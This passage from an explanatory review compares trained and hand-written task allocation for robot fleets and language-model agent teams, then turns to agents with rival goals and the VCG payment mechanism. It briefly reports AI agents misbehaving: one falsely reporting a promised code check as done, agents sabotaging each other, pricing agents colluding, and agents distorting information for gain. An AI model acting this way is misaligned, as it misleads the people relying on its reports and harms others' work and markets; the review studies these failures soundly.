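| Picker robots, small | 4, 8 | 52.7 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
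| Picker robots, large | 7, 14 | 67.1 | 82.2 | 86.0 |

Teams with a trained manager beat the best rule by 11–19% with human pickers and by 27–28% with picker robots. In the large warehouse with human pickers, workers without a manager beat the rule by less than 3%. The manager is a central allocator, so these results support training an allocator at least as much as doing without one.

The manager also helped with the symmetry problem. In the larger warehouse with picker robots, workers that shared one network averaged 72.1 order lines an hour without a manager and 85.0 with one. Krnjaic and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the workers' identical policies, which led to frequent collisions and deadlocks. The manager sent the workers to different zones, so they could behave differently even with the same policy.

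The comparison meets only some of the conditions for fairness. Every agent received the current and target locations of all the others, so the trained teams needed about as much communication as a central allocator. No baseline used an optimising allocator such as the Hungarian method. The scores are averages over the last 50 training episodes, so the researchers scored each team in a warehouse where it had already practised thousands of times. The results therefore show that training can adapt a team to a particular warehouse, but not how the team would cope if the layout or the orders changed.

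### A trained assigner against tuned rules

*The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave hand-written rules a fairer test. The study simulated a sorting warehouse of Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform, using item sequences from the company's logs. When a robot receives an item at a pickup port, an assigner chooses which of the delivery ports that need the item the robot should visit. The study compared one assigner trained by reinforcement learning with several written by hand, all using the same path planner.

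The simplest rule sends the robot to the closest port. In a crowded warehouse, this keeps robots near the pickup ports, where they block one another. An adaptive rule therefore measures what share of the floor cells are occupied in the half of the warehouse that contains the pickup ports. It sends the robot to the closest port if that share is below a threshold, and to the farthest port otherwise. The researchers searched for the threshold that gave the shortest makespan, which is the time until the last item in a sequence arrives.

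| Robots | Best hand-written rule | Makespan with that rule | Makespan with the trained assigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Closest port | 412.9 | 425.0 |
| 40 | Closest port | 376.3 | 372.1 |
| 50 | Adaptive | 348.6 | 350.2 |
| 60 | Adaptive | 335.5 | 342.7 |
| 70 | Adaptive | 333.4 | 338.8 |

The trained assigner outperformed the best rule only with 40 robots, and no difference exceeded 3%. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results gives the rules a slight advantage, so the result at 50 robots should be treated as a tie. Even so, a rule with one adjustable number did as well as a trained network, and people can read the rule and predict what it will do.

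The two studies differ in their tasks as well as their baselines. Krnjaic and colleagues' vehicles and pickers had to meet, which is hard to capture in a short rule, while Meituan's robots deliver alone and mainly need to avoid crowding. Training may therefore help more when tasks depend on one another, though neither study isolates this factor.

### Allocators in a storm

An allocator can also misjudge how much effort a task will take, in ways that training partly corrects. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, simulated robot boats at sea, where storms slowed them and blocked some of their messages. Some tasks needed one boat, some needed a boat of a particular type, and others could not start until several boats with the right combined abilities had arrived.

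The researchers trained a policy that each boat runs for itself, using whatever information it has received about tasks and teammates. They compared it with four allocators in 18 settings, each with 100 simulated missions. The trained policy had the shortest average makespan in every setting. The table shows results for the smallest and largest teams with one mix of tasks.

| Method | Who decides | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
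|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Each boat | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Greedy rule using the boat's own costs | Each boat | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| CBBA | The boats, by exchanging bids | 90.5 | 105.3 |
| Greedy rule using all available boats' costs | Central planner | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Hungarian method | Central planner | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The policy trained with at most 30 boats and 150 tasks, but it still led with 100 boats and 400 tasks. Its lead over the best allocator shrank from 12% to 5% in these two columns. With 100 boats, the gap was 4.2 time steps, while results varied between missions by about 25. That single comparison could be due to chance, but a consistent lead across all 18 settings is much less likely to be.

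However, the learned policy had an advantage in this comparison. No method could see where the storms were, but the policy had trained on thousands of stormy missions, while the allocators estimated travel and working times as if the sea were calm. A fairer test would multiply their estimates by the average delay seen in training, or use a learned model to supply the costs. The Hungarian method also minimised the total cost of the current assignments, whereas the test measured when the whole mission ended. This may help explain why it did worse than the central greedy rule, even though it solved each assignment problem exactly.

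Communication also affected the methods differently. Under the central planners, a boat could act only if its report reached the planner and a command came back. Otherwise it did nothing, even when an obvious task was nearby. Lin and colleagues suggest that this hurts small teams most, since each idle boat is a larger share of the team. A central allocator with a simple fallback, such as letting a boat without a command choose its own task, would have been a stronger baseline.

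### Robots that cannot talk

Jamming or a need for stealth can prevent robots from communicating at all. Apartsin, Meshulam and Aperstein (2026), in *Acting on the Unseen*, simulated 30 robots that could not communicate and did not know which of 240 tasks suited them. Each robot chose a task in each of 50 rounds and could observe, with some error, the choices and results of a fixed subset of the team.

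Their method, SwarmCF, has each robot learn during the mission by collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend products. It assumes that a few hidden traits determine how well a robot suits a task. With d traits, robot i's reward for task j is

R(i, j) = p(i, 1) u(j, 1) + p(i, 2) u(j, 2) + … + p(i, d) u(j, d)

where the p values are the robot's abilities and the u values are the task's requirements. Suppose the only traits are lifting and eyesight, and a robot has abilities 3 and 1. A task with requirements 2 and 1 then earns it 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the robot knows every task's requirements, two suitably different tasks reveal both of its abilities, and it can predict its reward for the other 238.

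The robot does not know the requirements at first, so it estimates them from its teammates' results. It holds its estimates of the robots' abilities fixed while it finds the requirements that best fit the results, then holds the requirements fixed while it re-estimates the abilities. It repeats both steps as new results arrive. Apartsin and colleagues proved that a robot can predict its performance on a task exactly only if its own abilities are a weighted combination of those of the teammates it has seen try the task. The proof assumes no observation errors and enough overlapping observations to fix a common scale. For example, a robot cannot learn how much eyesight a task needs by watching robots that can only lift.

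When several robots could work on the same task without penalty, SwarmCF scored 0.42, about 80% of the 0.53 scored by a central allocator that had access to every reward and used the Hungarian method. On this scale, 0 is random choice and 1 is choice with perfect knowledge.

In another experiment, where only the first robot to select a task could earn anything from it, SwarmCF achieved 42% of the central allocator's result, down from 80%. Apartsin and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of coordination, but the robots also saw half of their teammates instead of a quarter and chose from all 240 tasks instead of a random 20. The central allocator had full information and controlled every choice, so the remaining gap reflects both the robots' limited information and their lack of coordination.

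SwarmCF had a collision rate of about 12%, compared with 97% for a learner that estimated each task separately. SwarmCF's robots had no rule for keeping apart, but they preferred different tasks because they had different abilities and had seen different teammates. The other learner's rate was so high largely because similar learners were given the same long list of tasks. It fell to 25% when each robot received its own random list of 20. Giving robots different options can therefore provide some of the benefit of coordination.

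Apartsin and colleagues report a further remedy from follow-up work. Each robot draws a fixed offset at the start and never shares it. These offsets can separate robots whose estimates are nearly the same. If two tasks look worth 8.0 and 7.9 to everyone, small private adjustments will lead some robots to the second. This makes clashes less likely but does not rule them out. Apartsin and colleagues state that the offsets roughly doubled the reward under the most severe competition for tasks, but they give no data to support this.

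The study excluded auctions because they normally need messages. *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) describes an auction that works without them. Each robot uses its own sensors to track its neighbours' positions and runs the whole auction internally. In simulation, a tracking method that kept the neighbours' identities separate led to more completed tasks and fewer reassignments than two alternatives. There is no proof yet that the robots will agree. Each internal auction gives a task to one winner, but two robots with different estimates can each conclude that they have won the same task.

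### Ways to combine training and allocation

Many practical designs combine trained and fixed components. In *Together We Rise*, Pal, Chauhan and Baranwal (2025) combine a trained task allocator with fixed navigation controllers. One network picks a task from a queue of five, and another picks the robot to do it, which may still be busy with an earlier job. The controllers then steer the robots and keep them from colliding.

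The researchers trained the networks in turns, with one learning for 40 episodes while the other stayed fixed. The test score combined the distance robots drove to their tasks with the time tasks spent waiting, so lower was better. The main baseline compared every pairing of a robot with a queued task and chose the quickest to complete. With ten robots and tasks arriving evenly over time, the trained system's score was 13% lower than the baseline's on average, and still 12% lower when the system had trained on tasks that arrived in a burst. When the test tasks arrived in a burst, the advantage was only 3–4%, whichever pattern the system had trained on.

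These tests go beyond the training data, but the baseline did not account for how long tasks had been waiting, even though waiting time counted toward the score. Pal and colleagues suggest that the trained system did better because it had learned what tasks to expect. An allocator given a forecast of upcoming tasks might perform closer to the trained system.

The allocator and the workers can also learn together. In *ALMA* (2022), Iqbal, Costales and Sha trained a central allocator along with the policies that carry out its assignments. They tested it on a simulated burning city and on battles in the video game StarCraft II, not on robots. With eight agents and three subtasks, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible allocations, and the number triples with each extra agent. One network therefore proposes a sample of promising allocations, assigning agents one at a time based on the assignments already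 made. Another network estimates the value of each proposal, and the allocator uses the best. Each agent then sees only what is relevant to its own subtask.

ALMA did better than hand-written allocation rules in most settings. In one StarCraft test, fighting policies trained under a hand-written allocator succeeded roughly four times as often when they were switched to ALMA's allocator without further training. Training the allocator and policies together worked better still, because each could adapt to the other, but an engineer who replaces one may then have to retrain the other.

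Another combination uses training only to estimate costs or values, and leaves the choice to a solver or an auction. Iqbal and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Carion and colleagues in which a learned function supplies the inputs to a solver, and constraints prevent the solver from sending more agents to a subtask than the subtask needs. This design addresses the weakness of the boat allocators, because experience can correct the cost estimates while the constraints stay in force.

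Training can also set which robot plans first. *Prioritised planning* computes robots' paths one at a time, and each robot treats the paths already planned as moving obstacles. The order matters because a robot planned early may block a later one. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) trained a network to propose the order and left the planner unchanged, so any gain came from the order. Throughput per robot was on average 25% higher than with random orders, which are a weak baseline, and computing time was about the same. A planned order would also have prevented the jam at the door.

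### Can a trained allocator guarantee separate tasks?

Li, Ren and colleagues write in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) that learning-based methods "often struggle to guarantee conflict-free task assignment". They make this claim in their review of earlier work and cite no experiment for it there. It is correct for robots that each choose a task from their own policy, because no constraint links their choices.

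A fixed mechanism around the network can provide the guarantee, so the claim does not hold for all learned allocators. In Zhu and colleagues' warehouse, the system assigns ports to one robot at a time and deletes each demand immediately after assigning it. Even a badly trained assigner therefore could not assign the same demand twice, though it could send a robot to a distant port. The table shows what provides the guarantee in each design.

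| System | What training decides | What prevents duplicate assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The delivery port | The system deletes a demand once it has assigned it |
| Pal and colleagues | The task, then the robot | Each decision pairs one queued task with one robot, and the task leaves the queue |
| Krnjaic and colleagues | The zone, then the location | A mask bars pickers from locations that others are already heading to |
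| Cardei and colleagues' STAT | Each agent's choice of task | The closest agent keeps a contested task, and assigned tasks disappear from the options |
| Carion and colleagues | The inputs to a solver | The solver's constraints |
| Lin and colleagues | Each boat's choice of task | Nothing guarantees it; training penalises sending more ability than a task needs |
| Iqbal and colleagues' ALMA | The subtask and the actions | Nothing, because several agents may share a subtask |
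| Apartsin and colleagues' SwarmCF | Each robot's estimates | Nothing guarantees it; different estimates make clashes rarer |

Krnjaic and colleagues' mask covers pickers that are already on their way, so it would not by itself stop two pickers from choosing the same location at the same moment. When no new tasks are available, Pal and colleagues' system fills gaps in its queue with copies of a waiting task, so its guarantee also depends on removing the copies once a robot has the task. Faults like these would be in ordinary program code, which engineers can inspect and test far more easily than a trained network.

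Li and colleagues mention a version of CBBA, a consensus auction, in which a neural network helps score the tasks while a hand-written rule still resolves conflicts. A trained network's scores may break CBBA's condition of diminishing gains, and the auction could then run forever. A central solver avoids this problem because its constraints do not depend on the costs.

### Results from working fleets

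All the above comparisons of trained and untrained allocation took place in simulation. Li and colleagues ran their own system on small wheeled robots, but it assigns tasks by clustering and auction rather than with a trained allocator.

The comparison closest to a working fleet uses a reference makespan of 416.1 for Meituan's current system with 50 robots. In simulation with the same number of robots, Zhu and colleagues' best combination of planner and rule cut this by 16%, to 348.6. Most of the reduction probably came from the new path planner, which brought the makespan down to 362.6 even when delivery ports were chosen at random. The researchers also calculated that 30 robots could match the existing system's speed, but they did not report a trial in the warehouse. Several of them work for Meituan's robotics academy, so these figures are best treated as company estimates until someone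 measures both systems in the same warehouse.

Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025) presents four designs for models that learn to predict how the company's warehouse robots will move, and compares how accurate their predictions are and how they improve with scale. The researchers expect such models to help with forecasting congestion, choosing routes and rescheduling work. An accurate forecast could improve an allocator's cost table, but prediction accuracy does not measure how many deliveries the forecasts add. A controlled test would run the same warehouse with and without the forecasts, under similar demand, and compare deliveries and blocked robots.

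## Language-model agents: managers, peers and shared code

A robot allocator usually starts with a list of tasks, but a team of language-model agents often starts with a single request, such as "build a chat application". The team has to split that request into tasks before it can assign them. It also has to merge the text or code that the agents produce, and pieces that work separately may not work together.

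### What an orchestrator does

An orchestrator is a language-model agent that splits a job into tasks and assigns them to worker agents. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as editing a graph. Each task is a node, and an arrow from one task to another means the second depends on the first. For a client's quarterly report, the orchestrator might create tasks for collecting the figures, writing the text and adapting it to the client, and link them in that order. It gives each task to a worker with suitable skills and reads the results as they arrive. If the client version fails a check, the orchestrator can stop the work, split the task further or assign it to another worker.

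The graph can represent tasks that depend on one another, which the basic assignment problem leaves out. But nothing ensures that an orchestrator includes each piece of work exactly once, so it can put the same work in two tasks or omit part of the job.

Masters and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the manager of 20 simulated workflows, such as a marketing campaign and a university accreditation, running each five times. One version of the manager assigned every task at the start and did not intervene again. Another reasoned before each action and could revise the plan as it went. A third had to take a randomly chosen type of action at each step.

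| Manager | Goal completion (0 to 1) | Adherence to constraints (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The step-by-step manager was also slower in 16 of the 20 workflows, often because later tasks had to wait for a person to finish an earlier one. But it followed more of the rules, so its interventions had some value. Neither version did well on goals, rules and time together.

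Coding agents usually work in separate copies of a repository, the store that holds a project's files, and merge their edits as the last step. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, can merge the edits automatically if they affect different lines, and it reports a merge conflict if they overlap. A program can still fail after a clean merge. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent writing a function that returns a list while another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure. Git merges the two edits without a conflict, but the program then fails.

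### Which arrangements bind

Agents without an orchestrator need another way to find out who is doing what. They can post plans on a message board, agree that each file has one owner, or claim tasks from a shared list. Most of these arrangements are advisory, and so are an orchestrator's instructions if the worker has access to the whole repository.

| Arrangement | What stops an agent that ignores it |
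|---|---|
| Instruction from an orchestrator | Nothing, unless the worker lacks permission to do other tasks |
| Plan or promise on a message board | Nothing |
| File ownership set by a prompt or an agreement | Nothing, though the clash may show up at the merge |
| Separate copies of the repository | The agent cannot overwrite a teammate's unfinished work, but their edits can still clash at the merge |
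| Lock on a task or file | The system refuses the second claim or the edit, provided the agent has no way around the system |

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that makes file assignments binding. Before an agent starts coding, it declares which files or sections it will change and which others it might need to change. An ordinary program, not a language model, compares this declaration with those of the agents already at work. If two agents plan to edit the same section, one has to wait. An agent can't edit the "might need" sections at first. When it tries to edit one, the program repeats the comparison and either allows or blocks the edit.

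Permission to write expires after a time, and each new permission carries a higher number than the last. If an agent stalls and the system gives permission to another, the program can reject the first agent's late edits because they carry a lower number. This works only if every edit goes through the program. If an agent can write directly to the disk, the system can only check its work afterwards.

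Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of coding tasks. Without it, agents working in parallel completed two pairs. With the strictest setting they completed all six, but only because the system ran the two tasks in each pair one after the other, which removed the benefit of having two agents. With a looser setting, half the pairs still ran in parallel and the agents completed three of the six. When the tasks ran in sequence without the system, the agents completed four pairs, so the strict setting's lead may be chance. Nikolaev states that the sample is too small for comparisons.

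Other systems warn an agent when a teammate changes something it relies on. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues for planning over warnings, since agents work in seconds and a warning comes only after the change. Its planner gives each agent a separate part of the code before they start. This helps only if the planner correctly predicts which files each task needs and the agents stay within their parts.

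### Managers and peers on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared managers and peers across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
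- In a centralized team, an orchestrator splits the job, checks the workers' results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, peers debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some messages between workers.

Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could do less. The table shows the relative difference in score between the single agent and three of the teams. On financial analysis, for example, the single agent scored 34.9% and the orchestrated team scored 63.1%.

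| Task | Single agent's score | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

In the sixth set, command-line tasks, orchestrated teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent and independent agents 1.7% better.

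The financial work divides naturally among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third estimates the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the crafting needed a separate agent. The messages between them used up budget needed for crafting.

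Across all six sets, orchestrated teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, peer teams on 47.7% and a single agent on 46.6%. The type of task therefore mattered much more than whether the team had a manager. Both kinds of team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the statistical support is weaker than that. The term for shrinking gains from extra agents did not pass their strictest test. The term that passed shows only that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent also scores well. In a separate check, however, the 45% threshold matched the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

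The current version of the study, from April 2026, reports two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure divides the share of tasks a team fails by the share a single agent fails, and ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work their coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated teams.

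Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4% that a single agent failed, so the figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of failed tasks. The trace-level figures are consistent with an orchestrator catching workers' mistakes before they spread, but the trace-level measure had no significant effect of its own on performance after the researchers accounted for other factors.

Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, compared ten ways of organising teams that build web applications from scratch. The teams built ten applications in up to three rounds. After each round, an automatic grader scored the result out of 100 and sent back a list of faults. These are the average scores of five of the ten arrangements across three models:

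| Arrangement | How the work reaches the agents | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each agent finishes a stage and hands over to the next | 51.7 | 80.9 |
| Feature squads | Each agent owns a whole feature, from database to screen | 33.3 | 80.2 |
| Project manager | A manager oversees work that passes through stages | 34.8 | 79.6 |
| Swarm | Agents claim tasks as they go | 41.5 | 77.4 |
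| Open-source review | Agents submit changes for others to review | 22.7 | 70.4 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that heavy management lowers performance. The managed teams started well behind the pipeline, but the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points by the third round. Most combinations were run only once, so a gap that small could be chance. The low scores for open-source review are harder to attribute to chance. The researchers report that those teams often spent later rounds reconciling overlapping changes, whereas in a feature squad each reported fault already had an owner.

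### Two agents in one codebase

Assigning tasks is not enough to prevent conflict when the tasks overlap in the code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The 652 tasks came from 12 open-source libraries, and the two features in each task were compatible. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

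Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success probably fell partly because each extra agent normally adds another feature that has to pass. If each feature independently passed 83% of the time, success would fall from 69% to 57% and then 47%. The measured fall is steeper, so the larger teams probably also coordinated worse.

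Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, and conflict-free pairs named specific lines and files more often. Agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use.

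Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42% of them, one agent had stated its plan clearly and the other did not take it into account. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have found out because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

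A later report from CooperBench (2026) tested letting peers pull each other's code through Git and giving a team a lead agent. Some pairs that could pull each other's code ended up with identical code that contained only one of the two features. A team with a lead agent turned most of its merge conflicts into passing code, but the whole job failed when the lead's merge went wrong.

Two agents may work for different people and not know about each other. Mediratta and colleagues built 155 tasks of this kind. In complementary tasks, the two requests need a shared interface, as with the list and the dictionary. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, but a single careful solution can satisfy both requests. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

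| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator with both requests and a worker for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two peers that exchange messages and know both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents in turn, each with its own request | 54% | 77% |
| Two peers that exchange messages, each with its own request | At most 32% | At most 77% |
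| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The orchestrator did far better on contradictory tasks than peers that each knew only one request. When both peers knew both requests, they did about as well as the orchestrated team. Six setups with other models gave the same result, averaging 46% for the orchestrator and 48% for the informed peers. The orchestrator's advantage seems to come mainly from knowing both requests, and much less from its authority. But the orchestrated team was cheaper than the informed peers. On contradictory tasks with Opus 4.8, it cost 1.58 times as much as a single agent, compared with 2.74 times for the informed peers.

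Letting the agents work in turn also recovered most of the loss, at about the same cost as parallel work. But each agent has to wait for the one before it, which becomes impractical with a hundred agents.

Agents often read the messages too late or not at all, because they usually checked for them only at the start and end of a turn. They left about a third unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Informed peers more often agreed on one owner for the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Some of that difference may arise because agents find it easier to name an owner when the task is easy. The researchers built all the tasks to cause conflict, so the success rates do not show how often agents clash in ordinary projects.

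Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives further evidence that peers have trouble pooling what they know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while those known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%.

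### Larger teams at Anthropic

Anthropic also tested much larger teams in its August 2026 experiments. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. All received the same instructions and could use a shared forum to decide where to look. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to specific parts of the code.

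With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 10 per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the team's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two groups found a comparable number of flaws per token. Much of the team's lead therefore came from being free to search elsewhere. A fairer test of the forum would let independent agents search the same code for just as long.

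Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The independent agents found nine that the much larger search had missed, so assigning agents to places that others might skip still had some value. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This loose arrangement suits bug search because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work.

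Building software together is harder. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game, again with a forum and a shared repository. In one prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it prescribed roles such as programmers and play testers, and in a third, it named one agent "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from that agent. The prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. The CEO's authority came from an instruction, so this result does not show what a manager could achieve if its assignments were binding.

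The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the main code) that the teams eventually merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with fairly high code sharing.

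The agents in these experiments had no reason to work against one another. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions for migrating the same code, they sabotaged each other. Agents that set prices for rival sellers colluded.

### When identical agents choose alike

The symmetry problem also affects language-model agents. When 30 agents started an early version of the game test at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in Git) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen any name.

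Identical choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get ahead by running a program that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though a queue that gave each agent a turn would not require them to agree.

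Similarity is an advantage when agents need to give the same answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of goals. Each robot had its own copy of the same language model and data on every robot's distance to every goal. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. If several chose the same goal, each used its own copy to decide which robot should have it, without further messages. If the copies disagreed, the robots waited a step and tried once more. If they still disagreed, the simulator chose at random.

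Suppose R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both are closer to G. A rule that favours the lower-numbered robot sends R1 to G and R2 to H, so the team finishes after 8 steps. If both copies assign G to R2 instead, R1 goes to H and the team finishes after 5.

The researchers ran seven models on 100 maps, five times each, and compared every run with the lowest-number rule applied to the same rankings. Four of the models show the range of results:

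| Model | Agreement on the first try | Average finishing time with the rule | Average finishing time with the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

All seven models beat the rule on average, and the number of runs that failed to finish within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9. Qwen's copies nearly always agreed, but they still had more than twice as many clashes as Gemma's because their initial rankings were poor.

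The lowest-number rule is a weak baseline because it ignores distance. Every robot had the full table of distances, so each could have computed the best assignment independently and reached the same answer, as the robots in the DMCHBA method did. The best possible assignments averaged 13.17 steps, fewer than any of the models achieved. The experiment shows that copies of some models can settle a clash without talking, but a solver would have suited this task better. It also provides little evidence about teams that mix different models, or about agents that have different information.

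### Is teamwork part of the training?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, reported in January 2026 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to split jobs and run sub-agents in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, and kept the sub-agents fixed, which makes it easier to work out which agent's decision caused a failure. This kind of training improves how the orchestrator allocates tasks, but the sub-agents still receive their tasks from it.

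Public work on training agents to work as peers is more tentative. Khatua and colleagues point to Sotopia-π, a method for training language agents in social interaction. They expect such training to reinforce good habits they occasionally saw, such as dividing a file by line numbers and waiting for the partner to confirm. Mediratta and colleagues suggest using their tasks to train agents to negotiate interfaces and ownership. Neither group reports doing this training.

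The progress between Claude models in the game test is only indirect evidence of such training. Anthropic does not say whether or how it trained the newer models for teamwork. Sonnet 5 may have practised with other agents, or it may just write better code, handle Git better or keep track of more messages. A higher merge rate can also come from less teamwork, as it did with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Greater ability did not reliably bring more sharing either. Mythos Preview found far more security flaws than Opus 4.8, but its agents still kept mostly to their own files. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same amount of extra coding practice, let only one of them practise with partners, and then compare teams of each on the same repository.

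## Agents with different goals: false bids, sabotage and collusion

The allocators described so far rely on agents to report their costs honestly and not interfere with each other's work. That is reasonable for a team with one goal. When agents act for different owners, one owner may gain from a result that is worse for the group, which gives its agent a reason to lie, obstruct others or make private deals.

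### How a false report pays

Suppose that three companies each own one of the robots in the earlier example, and that a task is worth 10 minus its cost to the company whose robot does it:

| Robot | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| R2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| R3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With honest reports, the allocator gives B to R1, A to R2 and C to R3, for a total value of 16 and a total cost of 14. But R1's owner would rather have A, which it values at 8, than B, which it values at 6. If R1 reports that B is worth nothing, the original assignment appears to be worth 10. Two other assignments appear to be worth 13, and R1 gets A in both.

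R1 gains 2, while the true total cost rises from 14 to 17. The assignment looks normal because each task still goes to exactly one robot, but the allocator has correctly solved a problem based on false bids.

Asking agents to be honest may not be enough. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of language-model agents in which some could gain by withholding or distorting information. They report that warnings and fairness instructions often failed when the rules still rewarded exploitation. Another approach is to change the rules so that agents no longer gain by lying.

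### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does this with payments. The allocator chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the total for the others:

payment of agent i = (the others' best total if i were absent) − (the others' total in the chosen assignment)

If R1 were absent, R2 would take A and R3 would take B, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. With R1 present, R3 has to take C instead, and the total for R2 and R3 is 7 + 3 = 10. R1 therefore pays 1. The other payments follow in the same way:

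| Robot | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| R2 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| R3 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 3 |

If R1 now tells the same lie, it still gets A, but the tasks left for R2 and R3 are worth only 5 to them in total. R1 pays 11 − 5 = 6 for a task worth 8, which leaves it with 2 instead of 5.

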